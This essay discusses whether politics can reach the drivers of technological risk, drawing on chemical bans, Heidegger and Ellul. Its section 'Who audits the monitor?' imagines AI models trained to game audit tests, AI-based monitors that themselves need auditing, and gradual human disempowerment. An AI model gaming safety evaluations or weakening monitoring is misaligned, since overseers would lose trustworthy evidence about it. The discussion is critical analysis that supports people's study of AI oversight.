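# Whether politics and institutions can reach the underlying drivers of technological risk

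## The question and its terms

Technological risk is the chance of serious harm from making or using a technology, on any scale from one poisoned household to human extinction. Governments mostly deal with it one technology at a time, by banning a pesticide, licensing nuclear reactors or signing a treaty against a type of weapon. Since the 1950s some philosophers and social theorists have doubted that this can ever be enough. They think underlying drivers keep producing dangerous technologies, and that laws, elections and treaties never affect those drivers. Their opponents reply that the drivers are human choices and incentives, which institutions can change, or that governance can keep people safe without changing the drivers. Much of the present argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the question applies to other technologies too.

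### One ban, then the next danger

Flame retardants are a small-scale example of the problem. In 2003 California began to ban one called pentaBDE from home furnishings, because of evidence that it harmed children's development and might cause cancer. Furniture makers quickly switched to two related chemicals, TCEP and TDCIPP, and California now classifies both as carcinogens. Scientists call this kind of replacement "regrettable substitution". *Should potentially harmful chemicals be appraised by class* (2026), an article from the environmental news service Mongabay, describes this case and several others.

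PFAS, a large family of very stable compounds that repel both oil and water, follow the same course. A study of North Atlantic pilot whales reported in 2026 that levels of banned PFAS had fallen by more than 60 percent, while levels of the replacements were still rising. The Stockholm Convention, an international treaty on long-lasting pollutants, now restricts several of the older compounds, and *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in Sub-Antarctic Seabirds* reports that scientists are finding the substitutes more and more often in the environment and in living things.

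Bans can work, since the whales carry far less of what regulators banned. But regulators act on named substances, and a global inventory in 2020 counted 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for commercial production. Banning one does not slow the arrival of the next. The same worry applies to weapons, where the stakes are higher, because a treaty against one type can leave the rivalry between its signatories unchanged.

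The question is whether governance can reach the underlying drivers of technological risk. An underlying driver is whatever keeps producing dangerous technologies even after somebody has regulated a particular one. Governance is deliberate steering through laws, agencies, courts, treaties, standards or binding agreements among firms. IKEA's decision to drop PFAS from its textiles before state laws required it was not governance in this sense, because the company acted alone. A binding agreement among several furniture companies to do the same would have been.

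### Four levels of reach

Governance can act on harms after the event, on the use of a technology, on the pace and direction of its development, or on the driver itself. In road safety, a court that awards compensation to a victim's family acts on a past harm. A speed limit acts on use. A rule that every new car must have seat belts acts on development, because it changes what manufacturers build. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the car industry at this level.

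None of that changes why so many people are in cars. Where planners have put homes, shops and workplaces far apart and built no railway between them, people have to drive, and some will die in crashes however good their seat belts are. Dependence on cars is the underlying driver of these deaths, and public officials helped create it. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) writes in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s, favored cars over mass transit and vetoed a rail extension to Jones Beach, his popular public park. Another official could presumably have approved the extension.

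The levels describe what a measure acts on, not how much good it does, so a deeper level is not always a better place to act. For example, a speed limit can save lives this year, while rebuilding a city around trains takes decades.

California's regulation of flame retardants eventually moved down the levels too. The 2003 ban had removed one product, but in 2013 the state targeted demand for the whole group of chemicals by rewriting its furniture fire-safety rule. Makers no longer had to use flame retardants and could rely on less flammable fabrics and simple barrier layers instead. The federal government adopted the same standard in 2020. In a later study, which Mongabay also describes, people who replaced their old furniture saw the flame retardants in their bodies fall by half in about 1.4 years, compared with 2.6 to 5.2 years for people who kept their old couches, though the two groups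 may have differed in other ways.

Regulators can also cover more chemicals without addressing the underlying drivers of risk. Some scientists want them to assess whole classes of chemicals together, so that a manufacturer gains nothing by replacing a banned compound with a similar one. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, objects that members of a class can differ greatly in hazard. A committee of the US National Academies nonetheless recommended a class approach to flame retardants, with subclasses where the chemicals were too diverse. That would make substitution harder, but manufacturers would still have the same reasons to substitute.

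### What the driver might be

There are four main candidates for the underlying driver. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger held that the danger is an outlook no institution controls, and that technology's grip on society is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, "a symptom of something more fundamental". The French social theorist Jacques Ellul blamed technique, his name for all rational methods of maximum efficiency, which he thought extends itself and absorbs political attempts to control it. Others blame military and economic competition, which puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. A last group blames the interests of those who own and design technology. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Andrew Feenberg argued that the underlying cause of many modern problems is the exclusion of most people from decisions about design.

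The choice among these matters a great deal for politics. No court can summon an outlook. Owners and designers have addresses.

Even in the chemical cases, the underlying driver is not obvious. It may be chemistry, since manufacturers tend to replace a banned compound with a close relative because similar structures do similar jobs, or it may be what producers stand to gain. Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Regrettable for whom?*, point out that the phrase "regrettable substitution" suggests an unfortunate accident, and they cast doubt on that suggestion in their title. If producers knew, or could easily have known, that the new compound was no safer, then their incentives are what needs governing.

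### The sceptical argument

However much they disagree about the driver, the sceptics argue in the same way:

1. A driver produces dangerous technologies.
2. Governance acts only on what the driver produces.
3. So the driver keeps working, and the danger returns in another form.

The argument that politics cannot reach the drivers of technological risk depends mostly on the claim that governance acts only on products. For Heidegger and Ellul, this claim is close to a matter of principle, since a legislature cannot amend the kind of thing they describe. For those who blame competition, it looks more like a practical difficulty, since states could in theory agree to stop competing but may never do so. An opponent can therefore accept that a driver exists and deny that it is out of reach. Dependence on cars and the old fire rule both support the opponent, at least as examples of fairly local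 drivers that governments had created and could remove.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that new dangers will come faster than governance can deal with them. Dangers could keep coming but arrive slowly enough to manage, and later ones could be less severe. A city can have new fires indefinitely and still have an adequate fire brigade. This analogy fails if a single fire could burn the whole city, so the argument is strongest for technologies that could kill very large numbers of people at once.

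The sceptics' argument can be tested only if they name the underlying driver in advance and say what would count as an institution changing it. They can say, for example, that the fire rule was only the nearest link in a longer causal chain, and that the reform did not affect whatever brings hundreds of thousands of chemicals to market. This may well be true, but if sceptics respond this way to every success of governance, no evidence could count against their argument.

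People tend to use the argument's name for two different conclusions. The weak conclusion is that governance only delays harm, because new dangers follow the ones it removes. The strong conclusion is that governance strengthens the underlying driver, so attempts at control leave people worse off in the long run. Someone who accepts only the weak conclusion still has good reason to keep regulating, since the time gained may be useful and a long enough series of delays is hard to distinguish from safety. Someone who accepts the strong conclusion should want regulators to stop, or to do something very different.

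The strong conclusion also needs more proof. It requires evidence that regulation strengthens whatever produces the dangers, not just that dangers return after regulation. Chemical policy offers some support. *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution*, by Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, examines how regulators themselves have contributed to harmful substitution among PFAS. The old California fire rule is an even plainer case. It was meant to prevent furniture fires but helped put another danger into the foam, and removing that danger took a further regulation. These cases show that governance can create demand for dangerous things, but not that it generally must.

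The atomic bomb is a grimmer example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might make possible "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb. Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), Gregg Zachary concludes that a warning can start a race for the thing people fear. But the letter asked for faster research, not for limits on it, so the episode is better evidence about alarm among rivals than about regulation.

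### Does technology shape society?

People often confuse the dispute over drivers with an older one about whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The crude version, which Winner calls naive, holds that technology develops from an internal dynamic alone and then molds society to fit. Constructivism holds that social groups and their conflicts determine what form a technology takes. The instrumental view holds that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend on its users.

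One of Winner's examples shows why many scholars moved towards constructivism. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new molding machines, at an estimated cost of $500,000, in the foundry of his Chicago reaper works. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but they allowed McCormick to replace the skilled workers who had organized a union. After three years, with the union destroyed, he abandoned the machines. The labor dispute can explain this purchase, which a logic of ever greater efficiency cannot. Constructivists can also overreach. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel notes that one influential constructivist model leaves no independent place for what is technically feasible at a given time.

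Most people hold the instrumental view without thinking about it. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, illustrates it with the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Anyone who believes this will want governance to address the use of guns and the resulting harm, but not the guns themselves. Feenberg replies that a society full of guns is a different place to live from a disarmed one, whatever any particular owner intends, and that legislators can choose between the two.

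His lecture also contains a chart that clears up much of the confusion. It asks separately whether technology is neutral and whether people control it:

| | Technology develops autonomously | People can control its development |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism in Feenberg's narrow sense: technical progress drives history and serves universal human needs | The instrumental view |
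| Technology carries values and a way of life with it | Substantivism: the view of Heidegger, and of Ellul | Critical theory: Feenberg's own view |

Feenberg reserves the word "determinism" for the optimists in the top-left box, though he adds that most substantivists are determinists too, and in the broader sense both left-hand boxes qualify. Someone in the bottom-right box agrees with Heidegger that technology remakes how people live, but still thinks people can decide which technology to have.

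The claim that technology shapes society does not entail that politics is powerless. A determinist also needs the claim that nobody can alter the course of technical development. Van de Poel lists the two as separate assumptions, one about technology's impact and the other about how it develops. Winner accepts much of the claim about impact but draws nearly the opposite political lesson from the determinist's. He compares technical innovations to "legislative acts" because a highway system or a television network sets a framework for public life that may last for generations. If that is right, people should debate highways as carefully as they debate laws.

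Even if the constructivists are right that human beings make every relevant choice, it does not follow that a parliament can steer the result. Van de Poel observes that technology is often hard to govern for social reasons, including economic pressures, organizational complexity and the distribution of power. An arms race, for example, consists entirely of human decisions, yet each government in it may be unable to stop it alone.

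Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, say that scholars of science and technology have conclusively rejected determinism, but that it survives in public talk because it serves people who have grown rich and powerful through technology by making their choices look inevitable. Zachary similarly complains that politicians and engineers speak only of "guardrails" around AI and hardly ever of designing its "motor". Both are fair warnings about who benefits from a belief, but they do not settle whether the belief is false, since the claim that AI development is hard to stop could be both true and convenient for AI companies.

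Timing is a separate difficulty. Winner thinks societies have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before money, equipment and habit fix the choice in place. But the harms are hard to foresee at that stage, and once they are visible the technology is hard to change. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One response is to try harder to anticipate the harms. Van de Poel prefers to keep the technology from becoming entrenched for longer and to use the time for small, supervised trials, much as medicine already does with new drugs.

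## Heidegger's view that the danger is an outlook no institution controls

Van de Poel's supervised trials depend on people being able to stand back from a technology, weigh its benefits against its harms and decide what to do with it. Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) thought this habit of weighing and managing was part of the problem. He saw the underlying driver as an outlook that nobody chose and no institution controls, and he thought people who try to master technology are only applying that outlook again.

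Heidegger made the case in "The Question Concerning Technology", a lecture he published in 1954. He discussed the politics more plainly in a 1955 speech in his home town and a 1966 interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*. He gave the interview on condition that nobody print it during his lifetime, and it appeared in 1976, a few days after he died.

### The river and the power plant

In the lecture published in English in *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, Heidegger (1977) starts from the instrumental view that technology is a tool. He calls this view correct, and as true of a radar station as of a weather vane. But he thinks it misses what is distinctive about modern technology, which is how the world looks to people who live with it.

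Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The old wooden bridge joined the river's banks for hundreds of years without changing what the river was. The plant uses water pressure to turn turbines, the turbines drive machines that generate current, and a network delivers the current to whoever orders it. In this chain, the Rhine is a supplier of water power. Heidegger contrasts this Rhine with the one in the poet Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine". He anticipates the objection that the river is still there in the landscape, and answers that it is there as a sight the vacation industry keeps on call for tour groups.

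Heidegger calls whatever people see in this way, as stock waiting for use, "standing-reserve". An airliner on the runway is standing-reserve because every part of it has to be ready for takeoff. People can come close to being standing-reserve too, as when managers talk of "human resources" or a clinic's supply of patients. A forester may walk the same paths his grandfather did, but he now works for a timber industry that supplies pulp for paper. The paper goes to newspapers and magazines, which supply their readers with opinions. Heidegger calls this whole outlook *Gestell*, an ordinary German word for a rack or frame, which his translator renders as "enframing".

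Heidegger distinguishes modern technology from earlier ways of using nature. He says that a windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, and that a peasant sows the seed and then leaves it to grow, while modern industry demands energy that people can extract, store and redirect as they please. The distinction is less sharp than he makes it, since medieval millers also dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they needed it.

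### Why nobody can master it

So far this is only a description. To reach the conclusion that politics is powerless, Heidegger needs two more steps.

Heidegger first argues that nobody decided to see the world like this. He says Plato did not cause reality to appear in the light of Ideas, but responded to something that already addressed him. On his account, engineers and governments now are likewise responding to an outlook they did not create. As evidence, he notes that physicists in the seventeenth century already treated nature as a system of forces they could calculate in advance, while power machinery came only in the second half of the eighteenth. If the outlook came before the machines and led people to look for them, it is an underlying driver, and banning any one machine would not change it.

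The second step in Heidegger's argument is that managing technology means treating technology itself as one more thing to order and direct. An official who plans the best mix of dams and reactors looks at the power plant much as the plant's engineers looked at the river. People who think of technology as an instrument believe that everything depends on handling it properly, and the less control they seem to have, the more urgently they want to master it. Heidegger concludes that "human activity can never directly counter this danger". In "The Turning", a companion lecture, he says that forecasting decline and catastrophe is also "technological behavior", because forecasters collect symptoms and calculate outcomes.

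Heidegger denied that enframing is a fate that compels people. He thought that pushing blindly on with technology and cursing it as the devil's work were much the same mistake. In his view, someone who notices that enframing is only one way of seeing is already a little freer of it. He hoped art might help, since the Greeks had used a single word, *technē*, for both craft and the fine arts.

The second step is the weaker one, because even if regulators do share the outlook, their work need not fail. Regulators who set speed limits treat traffic as something to manage, and the limits still reduce deaths.

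### What follows for politics

Heidegger's 1955 "Memorial Address", published in *Discourse On Thinking*, honored a local composer, Conradin Kreutzer, but much of it was about the atomic age. Heidegger told his neighbors that technical advance would go faster and faster and that nobody could stop it. He said that no commission of statesmen, scientists and technicians, and no conference of business leaders, could brake or direct the history of the age, and that "no merely human organization is capable of gaining dominion over it."

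Heidegger's example of thoughtlessness was the Mainau Declaration, a plea for political action that eighteen Nobel laureates had made at Lake Constance that July. He cited its one cheerful line, which called science a road to a happier human life. He left out the laureates' warning that science was giving humanity the means to destroy itself, and their call for all nations to renounce force as a last resort.

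He also expected scientists to tame atomic energy. He said a far greater danger would arise precisely when the threat of a third world war had gone. People might then become so captivated by technology that calculation would be the only kind of thinking left, and they would have thrown away what makes them human.

Heidegger thought that people could be perfectly safe and still lose what mattered most, but the speech gives no reason to think that governance cannot prevent a reactor accident or even a war. Of the four levels of reach, he denies that governance can influence the pace and direction of development or the driver itself, but he says little against its power over harms and uses.

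Heidegger was blunter in the *Spiegel* interview, where he said he did not know which political system could fit the technological age and was not convinced that it was democracy. He called democracy, the constitutional state and Christian politics half-measures, because their supporters still believed that people had technology under control. He did not want engineers to rule either, because he said a technological state would be the most submissive and blind servant of technology's power.

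When the interviewers asked whether philosophers or anyone else could still influence events, Heidegger replied that no human reflection or striving could immediately change the state of the world, and that "only a god can still save us." The philosopher Giorgio Agamben, in an essay carried by Autonomies (2025), points out that Heidegger went straight on to say that people cannot think the god into being present, but can prepare themselves, through thinking and poetry, for the god to appear or to stay away. The god is not the creator of Christian theology, and the remark perhaps means that a new outlook would have to come to people, as the present one did.

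Until then Heidegger recommended "releasement" (*Gelassenheit*), a word that medieval mystics such as Meister Eckhart had used for letting the world go and giving oneself to God. In the Memorial Address it means saying yes and no to technical devices at once. A person uses them, since attacking technology blindly would be foolish, but can put them down at any time and does not let them lay waste to his or her nature. This takes constant practice, and it is advice for individuals, which a school might teach but a legislature could not enact.

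### Existential risk as "technological behaviour"

Since the early 2000s a small academic field has studied existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as threats that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently destroy its potential. Hecker's (2018) Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, applies Heidegger's argument to the field itself.

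Its researchers want safer designs for particular products. For technology as a whole, they propose watching for new dangers and "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Hecker classes all of this as technological behaviour because each proposal treats technology as an instrument to be handled better. Natural disasters also become engineering problems. Hecker quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who observes that people once died of exposure with the means of making fire beneath them, and calls the distinction between natural disasters and disasters of ignorance parochial. By that reasoning, an asteroid strike would be a failure to build a deflecting missile in time.

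Hecker argues that the instrumental view also biases people in favor of technology. If tools are neutral, people blame bad results on the users and still count the new abilities as a gain, so more technology looks better by default. They then answer the risks of one invention with another invention, and the risks keep changing. This is a claim about consequences that could be checked case by case, and differential development fits it. A moratorium fits less well, since people who ask a laboratory not to build something are not asking for better control over it, though Heidegger might have seen the request itself as another attempt at control.

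The label does not amount to a refutation. A missile that deflects an asteroid saves everyone, whatever outlook its builders had. Hecker grants much of this, noting that the researchers mostly want humanity to survive, a more ordinary wish than the craving for mastery that some of Heidegger's readers find behind technology. Hecker also faults Heidegger for saying almost nothing about extinction.

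The thesis draws a position between these two views from Heidegger's former students Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders. Anders agreed that technology is far more than a set of neutral tools. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being", 1956), he described "Promethean shame", in which people feel inferior to their machines and come to see themselves as faulty constructions. He wrote that if the wings could only drop Icarus as ballast, they would be free to conquer the skies. Émile Torres's recent work on "agential risk" concerns people who would destroy the world if they had the means. Hecker finds the same attitude there, because the user comes to look like the defective part as powerful tools spread.

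But Anders spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, and Heidegger's passivity infuriated him. In his notes he complained that Heidegger was fighting the forgetting of Being in a time of camps and the bomb, when the real task was to save existing human beings. He thought the bomb had made human choice more important than ever, because a few people could now decide whether there would be a future. His career shows that someone can accept most of Heidegger's diagnosis and reject his political passivity.

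### Thinking before acting on AI

In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), Iain Thomson applies Heidegger's ideas to genome engineering, synthetic biology and generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. He treats technology as a historical way in which the world makes sense to people, with a promising future as well as a dangerous one, and looks for a "free relation" to it.

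Thomson starts from a 1951 lecture course in which Heidegger told his students that the most thought-provoking thing in a thought-provoking time is that "we are still not thinking". The German word for "thought-provoking", *bedenklich*, ordinarily means worrying or alarming. Thomson takes Heidegger to mean that alarming developments also give people something important to think about, and that they will notice it only if they step back, at least briefly, from the growing pressure to act at once and take control before it is too late.

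This is much milder than what Heidegger told *Der Spiegel*, since someone who steps back briefly can still act afterwards. But if the Collingridge dilemma holds, a technology keeps getting harder to change while people think, and AI developers are unlikely to wait for them.

### An outlook that politics can restrain

Like Heidegger, Pope Francis blamed an outlook, but he drew almost the opposite political lesson. In his encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), he described a "technocratic paradigm" in which people approach the world as formless material, open to any manipulation. He drew heavily on the theologian Romano Guardini, though much of his description closely resembles Heidegger's. Francis denied that the products of technology are neutral, and he warned that finding a separate technical remedy for each environmental problem hides the deeper problem.

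In the same encyclical, Francis asks for stronger international institutions with the power to impose sanctions, and repeats a call by his predecessor, Benedict XVI, for a true world political authority. He later took the same approach to AI, urging states in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024 to adopt a binding treaty on its development and use. That June he told the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies that AI could strengthen the technocratic paradigm, and that political action was urgently needed on exactly this point.

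Unlike Heidegger, he thought people were still free to limit and direct technology, and that economic and political powers profited from the paradigm. If he was right, law can restrain those powers while education and religious conversion are used to change the outlook, which will take much longer. Heidegger would presumably have called this another half-measure, but it may still be worth taking, and Heidegger gives no argument that such laws would make the outlook worse.

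### Four objections

Heidegger's concept covers so much that it can hide moral differences. In 1949, in the lecture he later expanded into "The Question Concerning Technology", he said that mechanized agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers and extermination camps. He dropped the comparison from the published text. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that under such a "levelling gaze" the murder of the Jews looks like one event among many. In the best available defense, Hecker argues that "in essence the same" describes a condition that made both things possible and does not weigh them morally. That may clear Heidegger of saying that a tractor is as bad as a gas chamber, but it does not make the concept any more useful to a legislator, who must tell such cases apart. Feenberg similarly complains that the concept does not distinguish between technical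 designs.

Heidegger's apparent indifference to human survival is harder to excuse. In the Memorial Address he said that, compared with the coming technological attack on human nature, the explosion of a hydrogen bomb "means little". Hecker considers several explanations. Heidegger may have thought a wholly technical world worse than a dead one, believed that no practical action could help, or feared that thinking about catastrophe would draw him into calculation. None is very satisfying. A new outlook needs living people to receive it, so on his own view extinction would end every hope he had. The best reply on his behalf is that he was pointing to a second danger that others had missed, and never had to deny the danger of extinction. But a Heideggerian who says this has no reason to object to the statesmen and scientists working to prevent extinction.

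Heidegger's view is hard to test because he comes close to ruling out in advance that anything could count as an institution changing the outlook behind technological risk. In "The Turning" he writes that nobody can predict when or how the change to a new outlook will come, and that knowing this would even be ruinous. He also places the change outside cause and effect. If nothing causes the change, then no parliament can cause it, and politics is powerless by definition, whether past laws have failed or succeeded.

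In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognized the Whanganui River as a legal person, in a settlement with Māori tribes who regard the river as an ancestor. The legislature thereby treated the river as something other than a supply of water power. A Heideggerian could reply that the tribes had this outlook long before the statute, and that a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters. Both points are fair, but the law gave standing to a different way of seeing the river, and it is hard to know what more an institution could do to satisfy a Heideggerian.

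His defenders can say that he offered an interpretation, not a causal hypothesis, and that people should judge it by what it helps them notice, such as how odd the phrase "human resources" is. On those terms it does rather well. But such an interpretation cannot also support a prediction about what treaties and agencies will fail to do. For that he would need evidence about them, and he hardly mentions any.

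Heidegger's political record bears on his despair of politics. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and served it as rector of Freiburg University. An article in The New York Review of Books quotes him declaring that the Führer alone was German reality and its law and, years after the war, scorning "democratized decay". According to Thomson, he rejected the Nazis' biological racism and hoped, vainly and even megalomaniacally, to reshape their revolution in the image of his own philosophy. Hecker cites a 1948 letter to his former student Herbert Marcuse in which Heidegger wrote that he had expected a spiritual renewal of the whole of life. He had once believed, then, that politics could reach the underlying driver of technological risk, but he afterwards described Nazism as one more product of the technological outlook.

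Heidegger never fully gave up the earlier view. He told *Der Spiegel* that National Socialism had been moving towards a satisfactory relation to technology, but that its leaders were too poor at thinking to get there. In *Martin Heidegger e il suo celebre Spiegel-Gespräch*, Sola (2025) examines the interview in light of Heidegger's complicity with the regime and finds intellectual hubris in it.

Heidegger generalized too far from his own political experience. He had backed a dictatorship that promised to remake an entire people, and when it failed he concluded that no human organization could direct technology, including the democracies he had never trusted. An argument can be sound even if a Nazi makes it, and Heidegger had arguably learned at first hand how dangerous it is to expect salvation from a state. But his experience did not test the ordinary work of inspectors, courts and treaty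 negotiators. Ellul, who distrusted politics just as deeply, at least looked for its failures in the offices where officials do that work.

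## Ellul's view that politics is absorbed by the technique it tries to control

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. After the liberation of France, he joined the city council, hoping that people from the Resistance could help remake French society. He left in less than a year, convinced that politicians are powerless against the bureaucracy and that nobody can change society through political action. That became the subject of his book *The Political Illusion* (1965), according to Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*.

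Ellul had already explained in his best-known book, *La Technique* (1954), the obstacles he thought politicians faced. French reviewers almost entirely ignored it, and it gained its readership in the United States, where it appeared as *The Technological Society* in 1964. Heidegger also published his lecture on technology in 1954, and the two works have much in common, but Ellul had not read Heidegger. He had decided as early as 1934 that a man with such poor political judgment could not help him understand the modern world.

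### What technique is

Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that achieve "absolute efficiency". This includes machinery, but also filing systems, advertising campaigns and methods of teaching children to read. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) compares the idea with the work of the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought that people in modern societies increasingly act by calculating the best means to a goal rather than from tradition, feeling or moral conviction.

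Ellul gave technique seven characteristics. The examples below come from his own work and from Matlack and Elwell.

| Characteristic | What Ellul means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Standard procedures replace habit and personal judgment | American schools measure learning with standardized tests, and teachers teach to the test |
| Artificiality | A manufactured environment replaces the natural one | Lighting and heating do away with night and cold in cities |
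| Automatism | Once people have measured which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to choose | A financial model calculates the most profitable trade, and the trader makes it |
| Self-augmentation | Each technique creates openings and problems that lead to more techniques | Kitchen waste-disposal units help pollute rivers, and people respond with water purification and fish farms |
| Wholeness | All techniques belong together, and nobody can keep the good uses and refuse the bad | Police who want to be sure of catching criminals end up watching everyone |
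| Universalism | Technique spreads to every country and every part of life | Any country that wants to trade by large ships has to build the same kind of port |
| Autonomy | Technical possibility comes first, and economic, political and moral reasons follow | Industry and the military adopt automation because it has become possible |

Ellul thought that technique, though autonomous, still needed people to run it. Thousands of technicians make small improvements, each for a sensible reason, but nobody decides on their combined effect. He also proposed two laws: technical progress within a society is irreversible unless the society collapses, and it tends to accelerate geometrically because people can combine each new technique with all the earlier ones.

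Ellul acknowledged that companies can slow technical progress. They use patents to hold back rival inventions, and they put off buying better machines until they have paid for the old ones. He expected technical progress to overcome these obstacles eventually.

### How politics becomes technique

Ellul's argument about politics starts with the growth of the state. Private individuals and charities first developed many of the services that governments now run, such as schools and welfare. As these services spread across whole countries and became more expensive, the state took them over. It also had to deal with the pollution and public health problems that private companies could not or would not solve. This made elected politicians responsible for systems that few of them understood, and they came to depend on experts.

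Experts then narrow the options before voters choose. Elwell explains that, for Ellul, democracies and dictatorships face the same problems of housing, transport and air quality, and can solve them only by planning. Politicians set the broad goals, which usually come down to economic and military power, while technicians work out the means. Two parties may offer voters very different electricity policies, but ministers from both will have to ask the same engineers how to maintain the supply. If a representative intervenes on behalf of constituents, officials mainly see it as a disturbance. Elections, courts and constitutions survive, but the politician's remaining job is to keep the organizations running.

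Ellul found nothing in society that might stop the advance of technique. He thought the public admired records and performance too much to object for long, and that technicians did not accept moral judgments from outside. The villages, extended families and guilds that had once resisted new methods had given way to unions and professional associations, which were organized around technical work. The state might have slowed technical development, but it paid for the research instead.

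On this account, democratic debate only causes delay. Elwell's example is the Patriot Act, which gave the American government broad surveillance powers within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Politicians have debated and slightly modified the act, and many of its provisions remain in force. Yet Congress let three of its surveillance powers lapse in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a law that technical progress is irreversible.

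### Who audits the monitor?

Ellul also thought that attempts to control technique add to it. He quoted a maxim he had often encountered, "A technical problem demands a technical solution", and dismissed tools designed to master other tools as "techniques of the second degree". AI audits are an example of such tools.

Suppose a legislature requires an independent audit of every powerful AI model before its release. Legislators cannot test the models themselves, so they create an agency, which hires specialists. The specialists need a standard that all auditors would apply in the same way, so in practice "safe" comes to mean a good score on a set of tests. Developers train their models to do well on those tests, which makes the scores less informative. The agency then asks for monitoring after release too. No human staff could read millions of conversations, so the developer installs monitoring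 software, which is probably another AI model and also has to be audited. The public now gets reports about the monitor's error rate, although its original question was whether it wanted such models at all.

Elwell finds a similar pattern in the environmental impact assessments that American agencies carry out before major projects. The assessments advise decision makers, who often have other priorities, and they cannot cover every consequence. Computers and large datasets improve the assessments but have side effects of their own.

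The audit story is plausible, and it resembles what some AI researchers now call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little as institutions hand their work to machines. But it does not show that audits fail. Much depends on whether the agency can block a release. If it can, the developer faces a real limit, however much software and paperwork went into the decision. Ellul's description fits rather well when the agency can only publish a score.

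### Controlling the parts but not the whole

As Matlack stresses, Ellul accepted that people govern individual techniques all the time when they operate machines, build roads and print newspapers. But he argued that people adapt to each technique's demands while they manage it, and that nobody directs the combined result.

*Ellul and Technique*, an excerpt published by the International Jacques Ellul Society, concludes from this that learning to use a particular technique well "does not much matter". Each technique makes sense only as part of the whole, so people would have to change their habits or values altogether. Of the four levels of reach, Ellul can therefore accept that governance prevents harms, restricts uses and redirects the development of particular products, but he denies that any of this affects the driver.

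People can control the parts of something without controlling the whole, as drivers in a traffic jam each control a car but not the jam. But a city government can do something about the jam. London has charged drivers to enter the center since 2003, which discourages some of them from coming. Ellul could rightly point out that the scheme needs cameras to read license plates and computers to match them with payments, but it still keeps some drivers out of the jam.

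His argument also has a gap when applied to technological risk, because he mainly feared the loss of human freedom. To prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, it would be enough to control the few techniques that could kill very large numbers of people, without also governing filing systems, sports training and advertising. Ellul's best answer is that nobody can separate those few from the rest, since the same research produces medicines and weapons. This is a serious difficulty for some technologies, including much of biology and AI, but less so for a bomb that needs highly enriched uranium, which is hard to make and has few other uses.

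### The dispute at Santa Barbara

In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* brought about two dozen experts to Santa Barbara, California, to discuss technology for a week. The conference papers' editor wrote that people had to put technology "in the control of reason" to avoid its disasters. Ellul did not attend, but he sent a long essay arguing that technique as a whole had already outgrown such control. Matlack describes how the participants received it.

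Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster." Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish pioneer of radar, blamed Ellul's pessimism on a diet of printed paper, and said he himself had grown up on wood shavings and brass filings. The joke was a poor argument and not quite fair to Ellul, who had spent part of the war farming and raising sheep. Scott Buchanan, an advocate of liberal education, was far more impressed. He thought Plato would have come up with something like Ellul's theory if he had lived among modern machines and procedures.

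Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, had little to criticize except that Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. That criticism has turned out to be the most damaging one, though it sounds minor.

The journal *Technology and Culture* published a partial record of the conference later that year, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Both sides of the argument can find support in the crisis. Two governments had built weapons that could destroy them both, much as Ellul would have expected, but a few politicians then decided not to use them, often against military advice.

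### What Ellul thought people could still do

Ellul offered no program. He said he could see no breach in the system of technical necessity, and that any solution he made up would be wishful thinking. But he denied being a fatalist. In the foreword to the American edition, he called his forecast an extrapolation that events might prove false, and said it would hold only if people failed to pull themselves together or if nothing unforeseen intervened.

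In later essays Ellul came closer to a proposal, an "ethics of nonpower", in which people would agree not to do everything they are capable of, in private life and in public affairs. He left it unclear how such an ethic would take hold. Part of his answer was religious. He was a Protestant lay theologian, and he thought that only something wholly outside a total system could oppose it, which for him meant God. Critics who read only his sociology miss this half of his work, and he complained that nobody was reading his sociology and theology together.

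Ellul was also more active than his theory suggests. He worked with juvenile delinquents and campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism. According to Elwell, the student revolts of 1968 began to change his mind about whether anything could counter the growth of technique.

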